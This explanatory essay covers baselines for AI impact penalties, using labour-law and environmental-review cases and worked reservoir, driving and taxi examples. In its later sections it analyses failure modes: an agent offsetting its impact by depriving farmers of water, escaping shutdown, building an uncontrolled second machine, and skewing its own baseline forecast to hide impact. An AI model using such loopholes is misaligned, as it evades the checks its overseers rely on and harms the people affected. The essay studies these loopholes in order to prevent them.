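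Either baseline also affects the negotiations. Johnson thought that a union whose members keep getting raises has less reason to settle, and he pointed out that bargaining sometimes lasts for years. The majority replied that the same is true of any other term that continues after a contract expires. They could have added that a freeze gives the employer a reason to delay, since during inflation its real wage bill falls every month that the talks continue. Neither baseline is neutral between the parties, so it makes sense to ask which party can more easily tolerate delay and whether either is causing it.

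A later ruling effectively reversed the Board's broad reading, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which calls the 2015 decision "shocking". The older principle is that an employer has to continue raises during bargaining if employees have received them regularly enough to regard them as an established part of the job. That principle is much less controversial, and Johnson himself accepted it.

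States make their own rules for public employees, and some have rejected even that. Maine's highest court took the static view in 1995, in a dispute between the University of Maine System and its clerical and technical staff. The state's labour board had decided the university should keep paying scheduled step raises after the contract expired. The court disagreed, reasoning that the raises would change the status quo rather than maintain it.

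### Measuring a railway against 2030

Environmental review raises the same problem over much longer periods. Before a public agency approves a large project, it usually has to estimate the project's effects against a baseline. Under California's rules, the baseline is normally the environment as it exists when the agency announces the review. This baseline is fixed, and its usual defence is that people can measure existing conditions directly, for example by counting cars.

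*Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013) concerned whether an agency could assess a project against predicted future conditions instead of existing ones. The Authority planned to extend a light railway from Culver City to Santa Monica, with trains due to start in about 2015. It measured the effects on traffic and air quality only against the conditions it predicted for 2030. The Authority thought a comparison with present-day streets would be unrealistic, because the railway would run for decades while the region's population and traffic grew. A neighbourhood group sued.

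Some invented figures for the average wait at one level crossing show what was at stake:

| Year | Wait without the railway | Wait with the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the review | 30 seconds | – |
| Opening year | 35 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 2030 | 60 seconds | 55 seconds |

Drivers' wait is predicted to grow by 30 seconds by 2030 without the railway and by 25 seconds with it. Comparing 2030 with existing conditions is therefore misleading, because it blames the railway for a 25-second increase when the railway saves five seconds. But comparing only against the predicted conditions for 2030 leaves out the opening year, when the railway makes the wait ten seconds longer because trains are already blocking the road and few drivers have switched to them. Drivers could put up with the extra delay for years before the railway saved them any time.

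California's Supreme Court held that an agency may omit a comparison with existing conditions only if it shows, with substantial evidence, that the comparison would be misleading or uninformative. Expected growth in population and traffic was not enough by itself. The court more readily accepted a baseline set in the year a project will open, since this accounts for changes during planning and construction without leaving out the project's effects in its first years of operation. It found that the Authority had not justified using only a 2030 baseline, but let the approval stand because the missing comparison would not have given the public substantially different information.

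The court's caution about distant forecasts seems right. A prediction for 2030 depends on assumptions about housing, fuel prices and other roads, and few residents can check them. The agency making the prediction may also want to build the railway, which will look better if traffic is expected to get much worse without it. A gloomy forecast can make almost any project seem harmless. A fixed baseline is much harder to manipulate this way, though it can be unfair to a project that slows a decline without stopping it.

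An agency can avoid much of this by reporting more than one comparison. A reader who sees all five numbers in the table above can tell that the railway causes a delay at first and a small improvement later. A judge who has to grant or refuse an order cannot just report several comparisons, and neither can a designer who has to give an AI agent one penalty. They can still look at several baselines before choosing, and if all of them favour the same action, the choice of baseline hardly matters.

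Federal agencies compare a project with a "no action" alternative. In guidance from 1981, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality gave this phrase two meanings. For a new project, it means the project does not go ahead. For a revised plan for land the agency already manages, it means the agency continues to manage the land as it does now. The Council thought that imagining no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise". The Council repealed its regulations in 2025, but the National Environmental Policy Act has referred to a no action alternative since Congress amended it in 2023.

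Both meanings are moving baselines, because traffic may grow or a forest may age while the agency takes no new action. The Council also wanted agencies to include what other people would predictably do. In its example, if refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead someone to build a road and send trucks along it, the trucks belong in the no action alternative. Similarly, a forecast of the reservoir's water level without the agent would have to include engineers who would notice a leak in a week and close the valve. Leaving them out would make the agent's repair look like a much larger change than it was.

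### Recognizing an established trajectory

The labour and environmental cases suggest four tests for whether a trajectory is established well enough to serve as a baseline. No court has listed them together, and none of these decisions concerns AI, so both the list and its use at the reservoir are inferences.

The most obvious factor is regularity. Several annual raises in a row were enough in the Litton case, but one raise at Finley and eight scattered bonuses at Phelps Dodge were not. The number of repetitions seems to matter less than how easily an employee could have predicted the next one. Ten centimetres a day for three months is a clear pattern, but this week's drop in a level that has been rising and falling with the rain is not.

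A change that has only just begun can still be established if someone committed to it beforehand. In *Katz*, the Supreme Court set apart automatic increases "to which the employer has already committed himself". If an employer announces in writing that pay will rise every January until further notice, employees have good reason to expect the first raise. Likewise, a drawdown that began yesterday may be well established if the engineers published a schedule for it last year and the farmers planted accordingly.

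The third test is how much discretion remains. If somebody makes a new decision each time, past decisions are a poor guide to the next one, and continuing the pattern means making the decision for them. Suppose the engineers release some water every spring but choose the amount after inspecting the dam. An agent could follow the Litton approach by preparing for a spring release and asking the engineers how much water to release, but it should not average the last ten releases and open the gates itself.

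Finally, all this needs evidence. California's court required substantial evidence before an agency could use predicted conditions in place of observed ones. That standard is harder to meet for longer forecasts. Daily gauge readings might support a prediction for next week, but a prediction for next year also requires forecasting rainfall, water demand and what the engineers will do.

The planned drawdown and the stuck valve do better on these tests than one might expect:

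| Test | Planned drawdown | Stuck valve |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | The level falls 10 cm a day | The level falls 10 cm a day |
| Prior commitment | A published schedule | None |
| Discretion | Little, if the engineers follow the schedule | None, since nobody is deciding anything |
| Evidence | Gauge readings and the schedule | Gauge readings |

The leak fails only the test of prior commitment. It is regular, well measured and free of discretion, which makes it about as predictable as the drawdown. An agent that considered only predictability would protect it. Prior commitment is the test that depends on what people wanted, and it should probably carry the most weight in deciding whether a trajectory deserves protection. The other three tests mainly show whether the trajectory exists.

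Even commitment doesn't cover every case. If the valve had been leaking for thirty years, a village downstream might have come to depend on the water for its orchards. Nobody would have promised the villagers that water, but their expectation of it would be at least as reasonable as employees' expectation of another raise after several annual ones. An engineer who closed the valve without warning would cut off water that people had built their lives around. The agent should tell someone about the leak whether it began last week or thirty years ago, but it has much less reason to repair the leak immediately if a village depends on the water.

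The Finley dispute also shows why an end date matters. Suppose the engineers plan to lower the reservoir from 50 metres to 30 at ten centimetres a day, which takes 200 days, and then hold it there for the repair. An agent that took the current rate of decline as its baseline would expect the level to keep falling on day 201, and would treat it as a departure from the baseline when the engineers closed the gates. If it used the engineers' schedule instead, it would expect the level to stay at 30 metres. By day 300 the two baselines would differ by ten metres.

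## Writing the baseline as a formula for an AI agent

An engineer can read a drawdown schedule and know when the water should stop falling. But an agent with an impact penalty needs a rule that specifies a baseline state for every moment, including those nobody planned for. AI researchers have mostly used three such rules. The rules lead to different behaviour even in a very small reservoir, and under two of them the agent gains by taking water from farmers.

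### Three baselines in symbols

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step *t*:

*r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁ ; bₜ₊₁)*

Here *sₜ* is the state of the world, *aₜ* is the agent's action, *r* is its reward for the task and *b* is the baseline state; *d* and *λ* mean the same as before. Krakovna and her co-authors prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require permanent changes. A ban on making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from ever breaking eggs for an omelette, but a penalty lets it do so if the reward is large enough. Current work still uses this form. For example, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action, from the outcome of each decision.

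To write the baselines, let *I(s)* be the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step.

| Baseline | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | *bₜ = s₀* | The world as it was when the agent started |
| Inaction | *bₜ = I<sup>t</sup>(s₀)*, meaning *I* applied *t* times | The world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since it started |
| Stepwise inaction | *bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁)* | The world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action |

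The first baseline is fixed, while the other two change over time. The inaction baseline always starts its forecast from the first day. The stepwise baseline starts a new forecast each day from the reservoir's actual state, including the effects of everything the agent has already done.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and explained what each baseline assumes about the world. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged things as they want them, for instance by filling the reservoir to a chosen level. The inaction baseline makes sense if they have set up a process, such as a daily withdrawal. The stepwise baseline makes sense if people keep adjusting to what the agent does.

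### Five days at the reservoir

A reservoir holds 100 units of water, and farmers draw 2 units a day for five days. A factory needs 10 units, which the agent can deliver on any one of those days. The agent can also block the farmers without losing any task reward, but it must renew the block every morning. The deviation measure is the difference in water level. For the first two baselines, the penalty depends only on the level on day 5. For the stepwise baseline, it is the sum of five daily penalties.

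| What the agent does | Level on day 5 | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the farmers | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivers | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivers and blocks | 90 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

On the day of the delivery, the level falls by 10 instead of 2, which accounts for 8 of the 16. The other 8 comes from the remaining four days, when the level stays the same instead of falling by 2 a day.

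Suppose the delivery earns a reward of 15 and *λ* is 1. With the starting-state baseline, the agent does best by delivering and blocking, which gives it a total of 5, compared with −5 for delivering without blocking. With the inaction baseline, delivering and blocking is again best, with a total of 15 compared with 5 for delivering without blocking. Only the agent with the stepwise baseline leaves the farmers alone, because delivering without blocking gives it 5 and adding the block would reduce that to −1.

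The first two agents block the farmers for different reasons. Under the starting-state baseline, every unit the farmers draw reduces the agent's reward, so it would stop them even if the factory needed nothing, which is called interference. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to block the farmers until it has taken 10 units for its delivery. It can then bring the level back to 90 by keeping 10 units from the farmers. This is called offsetting, which can be useful in other settings but here deprives the farmers of all their water.

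A larger weight does not solve either problem. Delivering and blocking carries no penalty under the inaction baseline, so it stays the best choice however large *λ* becomes. Under the starting-state baseline, a weight above 1.5 makes the agent give up the delivery but go on blocking. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but they worried that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the reservoir example, no weight makes the agent deliver the water without blocking under the first two baselines, while any weight below 1.5 does so under the stepwise baseline.

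Applying the full inaction penalty every day would give the agent an unintended reason to delay deliveries to the factory. A delivery on day 1 would incur a penalty of 10 on each of five days, or 50 in total, while the same delivery on day 5 would incur only 10. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal that avoids this by penalizing only the change in the deviation since the previous step. If later rewards are not discounted, these penalties add up to the deviation on the last day, which is the value the table uses.

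The stepwise result also depends on the block lasting only a day. If the agent could weld the farmers' pipe shut on day 1, their later losses would happen even if it did nothing more, so each later day's baseline would include them. Designers have to handle such delayed effects separately.

### A formal test for interference

In 2018, interference was an informal idea illustrated by examples. In one, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and an agent that is only passing through takes the dish off the belt because eating it would be an irreversible change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defined the idea. An agent has an incentive to interfere if it can do better than the default course of action when the reward for the task is removed and only the penalty (or bonus) for side effects remains.

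In the reservoir example, this means ignoring the factory's 15 and comparing only the penalties. Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty is 0 for blocking and 10 for doing nothing, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. Under the other two baselines, the penalty for doing nothing is 0, the lowest possible.

The 2020 paper shows how easily the incentive arises. Its agent earns a bonus for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might give it later. Imagine a world with two states. Left alone, it passes from the first to the second and can never go back, but the agent can hold it in the first. From the first state the agent could still reach either one, so holding the world there keeps more tasks possible. If *F(0)* and *F(1)* are the probabilities that a later task will require the first or the second state, and *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts each further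 step of delay, it will interfere whenever

*F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)*

With *γ* at 0.99, the agent keeps the world in the first state unless the second is at least a hundred times as likely to be needed. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by giving no credit for tasks that would have become impossible by default, and they prove that this works in any world without randomness.

An agent can pass the test and still be unsafe for the farmers. The agent with the inaction baseline passes, but in the table it takes all their water once it has a delivery to cancel. The test uses an agent with no task, so it can detect blocking for its own sake but not blocking that makes up for something the agent did.

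### Whose water the penalty counts

Part of the problem in the reservoir example comes from measuring only the water level. When the agent delivers and blocks, the level ends at 90, as it would have without the agent, but 10 units have gone to the factory instead of the farmers.

A designer could also track how much water the farmers have received and add the two deviations together:

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction |
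|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Blocks the farmers | 0 | 20 |
| Delivers | 30 | 10 |
| Delivers and blocks | 10 | 10 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent no longer gains by blocking the farmers, but it doesn't lose anything either. If the designer counts the farmers' water double, delivering and blocking carries a penalty of 20, and the agent will deliver without blocking. So the designer has to make a value judgment about how much a farmer's unit matters compared with a unit in the reservoir. The better measure makes the fixed baseline worse, because the farmers had received nothing on the first day and the agent is now penalized twice for every unit they draw.

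Tracking more things makes the weights more important. Naiff and Goel retell an example in which an AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that over a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets. If the penalty counted the mass that moved, killing every human would barely add to it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes the narrower approach of listing what counts, in a contract that names the outside systems an agent's actions might affect, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments. That seems workable for office software, but somebody again has to think of everything worth listing.

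### Relative reachability

Another approach is to measure what remains possible. *R(x; y)* represents how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. In a world without randomness, *R* is *γ<sup>N</sup>* if the quickest route takes *N* steps, and 0 if there is no route. With no discounting (*γ* = 1), *R* is 1 whenever a route exists.

The obvious penalty is 1 − *R*(actual; baseline), which depends on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, but it gives every irreversible act the maximum penalty of 1. Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that breaking an egg would then carry the same penalty as setting the kitchen on fire, so a cook who has to break an egg has no further reason to be careful.

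Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the whole range of states the agent could reach:

*d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)*

For each state *x*, the agent pays for any loss of access compared with the baseline, and it gets no credit for gains.

Suppose the agent can deliver the factory's water through a gate or by cutting through an embankment. The water is either high or low and the embankment is either intact or cut, which makes four possible states. The agent can't reverse either change. The baseline is high water behind an intact embankment, from which it could reach all four states. Using the gate leaves low water and an intact embankment, from which it can reach only two, so without discounting the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it cuts the embankment, it can reach only the state it is in, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.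 The simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases, whereas relative reachability gives the agent a reason to use the gate.

The calculation needs a value for every pair of states, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a game with billions of states, which would mean at least a billion billion pairs.

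### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation, the method of *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent never has to pursue these goals, but it loses reward if an action changes how well it could pursue them. If *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the most reward it could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

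*Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

The penalty is stepwise because it compares the action with doing nothing at this step. Because of the division, the penalty doesn't depend on the reward's units, so doubling the reward for every auxiliary goal leaves it unchanged.

Take the stuck valve, and suppose there are two auxiliary goals. One is to supply a fish farm, which needs high water, and the other is to repair the foot of the dam, which needs low water. These are the most the agent could achieve on each:

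| Auxiliary goal | If the agent closes the valve | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the fish farm | 10 | 4 |
| Repair the foot of the dam | 2 | 6 |

The changes are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. Dividing by 4 + 6 gives a penalty of 1. If the penalty counted only losses, as relative reachability does, it would be 4/10 = 0.4.

The designer can choose the goals without knowing what people really want. Turner and colleagues even generate them at random, because they reason that goals tend to depend on the same things. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor hampers every objective that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention. Overman and Bayati keep the structure of the penalty but replace the goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models.

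Penalizing an agent for gains in ability, as well as losses, gives it a reason to accept correction. An agent that is due to be shut down could achieve almost nothing once it was off. Escaping shutdown would leave it better able to pursue every goal than under this default, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage escape. The disadvantage of penalizing gains, which Krakovna and colleagues raised in 2018, is that it also discourages desirable changes.

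Without discounting, an agent penalized only for lost reachability can close the stuck valve or stop the engineers' planned drawdown without penalty, because it can always drain a full reservoir later. An agent penalized for gains as well as losses has a reason to allow both the leak and the drawdown. Neither measure distinguishes the two cases, since the water and the options it provides are the same in both. In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues defend using a default by saying that the agent does not cause bad outcomes that would happen anyway. That is a good reason not to penalize the agent for ignoring the leak, but it is not a reason to penalize it for closing the valve.

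Both measures also concern the agent's options rather than the farmers'. If the agent blocks the farmers' water today but could give them the same water next week, it has lost few options, even if a week is a long time for the crops. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in which the agent builds a second machine that it does not control. Because the penalty counts only the first agent's abilities, the second machine can gain any amount of power without increasing the penalty.

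### Predicting a world that never happened

The starting-state baseline needs no forecast. The stepwise baseline needs a forecast for one day, or for longer if the designer wants to catch delayed effects. The inaction baseline needs a forecast for the whole time the agent operates.

Suppose a storm on day 4 adds 5 units to the reservoir. An agent that has done nothing will see a level of 95 on day 5, while its baseline, calculated on the first day, is 90. The agent is penalized for the weather and could avoid the penalty by dumping 5 units. A moving baseline with a poor forecast can therefore give the agent the same incentive as a fixed one to undo changes it didn't cause, except that it would restore the predicted level instead of the starting level.

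The designer can correct for rain by adding the observed rainfall to the baseline, but correcting for people's behavior is harder. If the farmers hear about the factory's delivery, get scared and start drawing 3 units a day, the extra unit is an effect of the agent and should not go into the baseline. The designer needs a model of the farmers to separate it from an increase that would have happened anyway. *Low impact*, a page from the AI-safety reference site Arbital, describes an extreme response to this difficulty, in which an AI alters its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had done nothing.

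Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world in which the AI never switched on has a compact formula. If *X* means that the start signal gets through, *¬X* means that it fails, and *V* is any description of the world in coarse facts, the penalty is

*R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|*

If the only fact considered were whether the reservoir ends below 85 units, a delivery might raise its probability from 5% to 95%, making *R* 0.9. A storm that is 30% likely with or without the delivery would add nothing. Comparing probabilities has an advantage over comparing one simulated future with the agent and one without it, because a storm might strike in only one of the two and be mistaken for an effect of the agent.

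It is still hard to say what would happen if the AI never switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that its makers would probably notice the fault and try again, so an AI would soon be running anyway. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. That won't work at a reservoir, where an engineer would notice that the gates weren't moving and take over. A world without the agent is therefore different from a world in which the agent does nothing, and a designer has to choose which to use as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes them by giving the world without an agent its own set of transition probabilities. It also allows for the designer being unsure of those probabilities, either because they don't know how the world works or because they don't have time to write it all down.

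Weather makes forecasting harder still because it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two futures have little in common. According to Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), small disturbances grow quickly in storm clouds, completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, and affect planetary-scale weather patterns after about two weeks. Opening a gate could therefore change which days are rainy next month, and nobody could find out what the rain would otherwise have been.

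Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic world almost every action will appear to have an enormous impact, so the agent will do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm. Critics have also predicted drastic action. The Arbital page suggests that an AI whose every action rearranges the atmosphere might as well arrange it to suit itself. A reply to Armstrong's LessWrong post *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* warns that an AI might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects.

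Armstrong and Levinstein's *R* avoids much of this because it leaves out effects that the agent cannot predict, such as next month's rain. Lindner and colleagues object that more capable agents will foresee more of their own effects and so will be more inclined to do nothing. But the two-week limit on weather forecasts seems to apply to any forecaster, however capable. The objection is stronger for effects that an agent could predict further ahead, possibly including how people respond to the agent.

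The agent also needs a forecasting model whose uncertainty grows realistically. Selz and Craig gave six AI weather models starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and none of the models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, as if the atmosphere were more predictable than it is. Others showed growth that came from numerical noise, and in some of these the result depended on the type of processor. An agent using the first kind of model would be too confident about its baseline, while one using the second might mistake rounding errors for its own impact.

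*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) instead trains a model to predict only the difference an action makes compared with a reference. Events that the action makes more likely count as positive, events that it makes less likely count as negative, and events that are equally likely either way cancel out. At the reservoir, the model could leave out the storm and learn only what the delivery changes, but the designer would still have to choose the reference.

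In most of these schemes the agent estimates its own baseline, which gives it a way to hide its impact. Suppose it forecasts that the farmers will draw 4 units a day instead of 2. Its inaction baseline for day 5 is then 80, the same as the level after its delivery, so the penalty disappears without the agent blocking anyone. This can happen without dishonesty, since training might favour forecasts that lead to higher reward. A railway authority benefits in the same way if it predicts terrible traffic without its railway. The designer could have a separate model make the forecast before the agent acts, and check that model against the gauge on days when the agent is switched off.

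## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both need a forecast of what happens when the agent does nothing. They work best when doing nothing is harmless and everyone agrees on what it means. Both conditions hold for a robot that carries boxes, because it can stand still, but they often fail for an agent already controlling something.

### Letting go of the wheel

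Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing will probably cause a crash. They consider the stepwise baseline especially problematic here because it starts a new forecast from each moment of the drive, when the car is already moving.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second round a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the agent lets go of the wheel and the car runs straight on, then after *t* seconds it will have left its path by about

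*(30t)² / (2 × 500) = 0.9t² metres*

Steering the car and letting go of the wheel lead to positions 9 millimetres apart after a tenth of a second and 3.6 metres apart, about the width of a lane, after two seconds. A designer who forecasts only a tenth of a second ahead will see almost no difference between them. Over a two-second forecast, which can catch delayed effects, ordinary steering puts the car a lane away from the baseline of letting go. If the penalty counts every difference from that baseline, the agent loses reward for staying on the road.

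A penalty that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, avoids this because a working car can reach more states than a wrecked one. But almost any driving looks good compared with a crash, so if letting go of the wheel would have wrecked the car in the next lane, the agent could scrape that car without penalty.

Starting the forecast before the trip helps if the car was parked then. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver on the road, in which case the car is already moving in the agent's starting state.

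The physical effect of doing nothing also depends on the equipment, so two identical agents could have different baselines. At the reservoir, doing nothing could mean sending no commands to the gates. Some gates stay where they are when the signal stops, so the water would keep flowing at its present rate. Others have springs that close them, so the town would lose its supply.

### What people expected the driver to do

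Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used driving to argue for a different comparison in an online exchange with Krakovna about what people mean by "impactful". Shah thought people find new information impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be.

Krakovna replied that this captures the impact from every source, whereas a penalty should cover only what the agent caused. She imagined a ride on a crowded bus where one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. Compared with her state before the ride, she has suffered both harms. To isolate the first passenger's impact, she would compare the ride with one where that passenger did nothing and the thief still took her wallet.

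Shah suggested comparing the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. This gives the same answer on the bus, because people don't usually expect a particular stranger to step on their feet. It gives a different answer on the road. The stepwise baseline compares each driver with one who has just fallen comatose, which would cause accidents and a huge traffic jam, so by that measure drivers constantly have an enormous impact by continuing to drive. Under Shah's proposal, normal driving has almost no impact because people expect it, and a driver who did fall comatose would have a large one.

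Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline has problems. She noted that the ordinary inaction baseline would instead compare the outcome with a world in which the other driver had never left the garage. Shah doubted that anyone could say when a human's inaction should begin. He added that the roads would be empty if all the other drivers had stayed at home, so their driving would count as an impact on anyone it kept from driving at 120 miles an hour.

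Krakovna also pointed out that expected behaviour is itself a counterfactual, since someone has to model how the world would have gone if it had met people's expectations. Those expectations can be hard to find out and may be inconsistent. For example, a person can be surprised by what someone did and also feel that they should have expected it. Shah accepted that he had no clear way to turn his proposal into code. He meant it as an account of what people find impactful. He had no strong view on which baseline would best prevent catastrophes, though he thought the driving example counted against the stepwise baseline.

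Krakovna's reason for using inaction also allows other choices. Her comparison leaves out the thief because it changes only the first passenger's conduct. A designer could get the same result by replacing the agent's conduct with normal driving and leaving everything else unchanged.

A more serious problem with expected behaviour is that people sometimes expect very little. If a bus route is notorious for pickpockets, a theft there will not surprise anyone much, so it would count as a small impact. An agent that replaced a careless gatekeeper could be careless too without losing reward. The labour cases about annual raises depended on what employees could reasonably expect, and a designer would need a similar qualification. The agent might also reduce its penalty by announcing a harmful plan in advance, so that nobody was surprised.

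### Why the taxi stays in the garage

Lindner and colleagues argue that chaotic weather would discourage an agent from acting. Their argument also applies to other nonlinear systems, such as city traffic, where a small action can have a disproportionately large effect. A taxi pulls out of its garage, and another driver brakes, misses a green light and holds up the cars behind. An hour later, a thousand cars are in different places than they would have been.

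Suppose the penalty counts displaced cars, including the taxi, and the agent gets a slightly higher reward for a reckless trip because it is faster. These figures are invented:

| Trip | Reward | Cars displaced on quiet roads | Cars displaced in a busy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reckless | 12 | 101 | 1,100 |

On quiet roads, any weight between 0.02 and 10 makes the careful trip the best choice. In the city, the careful trip still beats the reckless one only when the weight is above 0.02, but any weight above 0.01 takes away more than the 10 points the careful trip earns, so no weight makes the agent choose it. The agent drives recklessly when the weight is below about 0.011 and stays in the garage when it is higher.

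The trouble comes from sensitivity to what Lindner and colleagues call typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, matters less because the agent can do most jobs without them. Lindner and colleagues think the deviation measure should solve the problem by treating a crash as worse than a harmless change in the cars' positions.

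Making the careful trip the default would also help, because the agent could then take it without penalty. A reckless trip would still displace about a thousand cars compared with the careful one, so any weight above 0.002 would deter it. But an equally careful trip down a different street might displace just as many, so the agent would have to copy the default turn by turn.

### A trusted driver as the default

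For tasks that need continuous control, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe. A car's policy might be to stay in its lane, keep a safe distance and pull over if a sensor fails. They warn that designing such a policy can take a long time and is not always feasible. They think researchers have to solve this problem before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

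An easier option would be to watch a trusted driver and train a model to predict what they would do. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* describes a similar arrangement in language models, where a model is trained with rewards but penalized for departing from a "base policy" that only makes predictions. The paper shows mathematically that if the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, the penalty may not reliably control an advanced agent. An experiment on a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice.

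This could go wrong in unfamiliar situations. With the usual form of this penalty, an agent that is certain to choose an action incurs a penalty of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the base policy gives that action. If a trusted driver would never cross a flooded bridge, *p* is zero and the penalty is infinite. But a model trained without examples of that driver near a flood can't rule out a crossing, so it might assign a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty is then only about 6.9, which a large enough reward will outweigh. The paper proposes replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

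Another default is to let a human decide. In 2021 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. In her setting, the AI chooses at each step whether to act or hand control to the user. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes her baseline as the expected performance of an agent that always hands over control. An agent can therefore satisfy the principle by always delegating, but it may act when it expects to do at least as well.

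This works for the highway case, provided that a human can drive the car. If the human is asleep, handing over control is no safer than letting go of the wheel. The baseline can also be very low, because people tend to use AI for tasks they find hard. If a user would probably fail alone, an agent that would probably fail too still meets the baseline. Kosoy judges expected outcomes by the user's beliefs, which protects the user from an AI that puts its judgment above theirs. But if the user underestimates a danger, the baseline will be too low.

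### The value of what would have happened

Kosoy compares how good the outcomes are, whereas an impact penalty usually compares how different they are. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also compares value. Its "baseline value" is the value the designer could expect if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below that counts as detrimental. The paper uses this baseline to judge an agent's performance, not to restrain the agent.

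When a robot breaks a vase, the outcome falls below the baseline value but isn't a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second reference point called orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world with randomly chosen contents. A drop from baseline value to orthogonal value undoes the benefits of human activity, and the paper measures smaller losses as a fraction of that drop.

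The paper illustrates this with a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The designer most wants to be near one square and most wants to avoid another. People have already moved the world towards the good square. Without an agent, they would have an 80% chance of moving it a step closer each turn until it got there. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the present state and the other 3.7 from the further improvements people would make.

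This split measures how much the choice between preserving the current state and preserving the current trajectory matters, although the paper does not discuss it that way. An agent that froze the grid on the first day would lose 3.7 out of 7.8, which is about 47% of the way to a catastrophe. The result depends on people continuing to improve things. The paper acknowledges that the baseline value could be negative if they made things worse, but calls such cases contrived. They may be contrived for the world as a whole, but a reservoir with a stuck valve is a realistic case.

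Researchers also often measure performance against an agent that acts at random. The paper rejects this baseline because random actions do almost nothing in some environments and could be very destructive in others. For example, steering randomly on a highway might well be worse than letting go of the wheel.

### Defaults that depend on duty

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the default action an explicit part of their definition of harm. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action. If the person would have been better off, the difference is the harm:

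*harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)*

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm, because anyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer treatment 1 for this reason, and that statistics about outcomes alone cannot explain the preference.

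They also show how a moving default can stop an agent from counting events it did not cause as harm it has done. Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the investment returns. An assistant that only tries to avoid risk never makes the trade, and may cancel the investment, because it treats every market loss as something it caused. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm makes the trade, because Alice always ends up $10 better off than if it had left the investment alone.

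In both examples the default is to leave things as they are, but an appendix to *Counterfactual harm* explains why this is not always the right default. Suppose a patient dies after receiving no treatment. If a passing stranger with no duty of care chose not to help, the default is no treatment, so the stranger caused no harm in this sense. If a doctor did nothing, despite guidelines that required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, which would have raised the patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. The doctor's expected harm is therefore 0.3.

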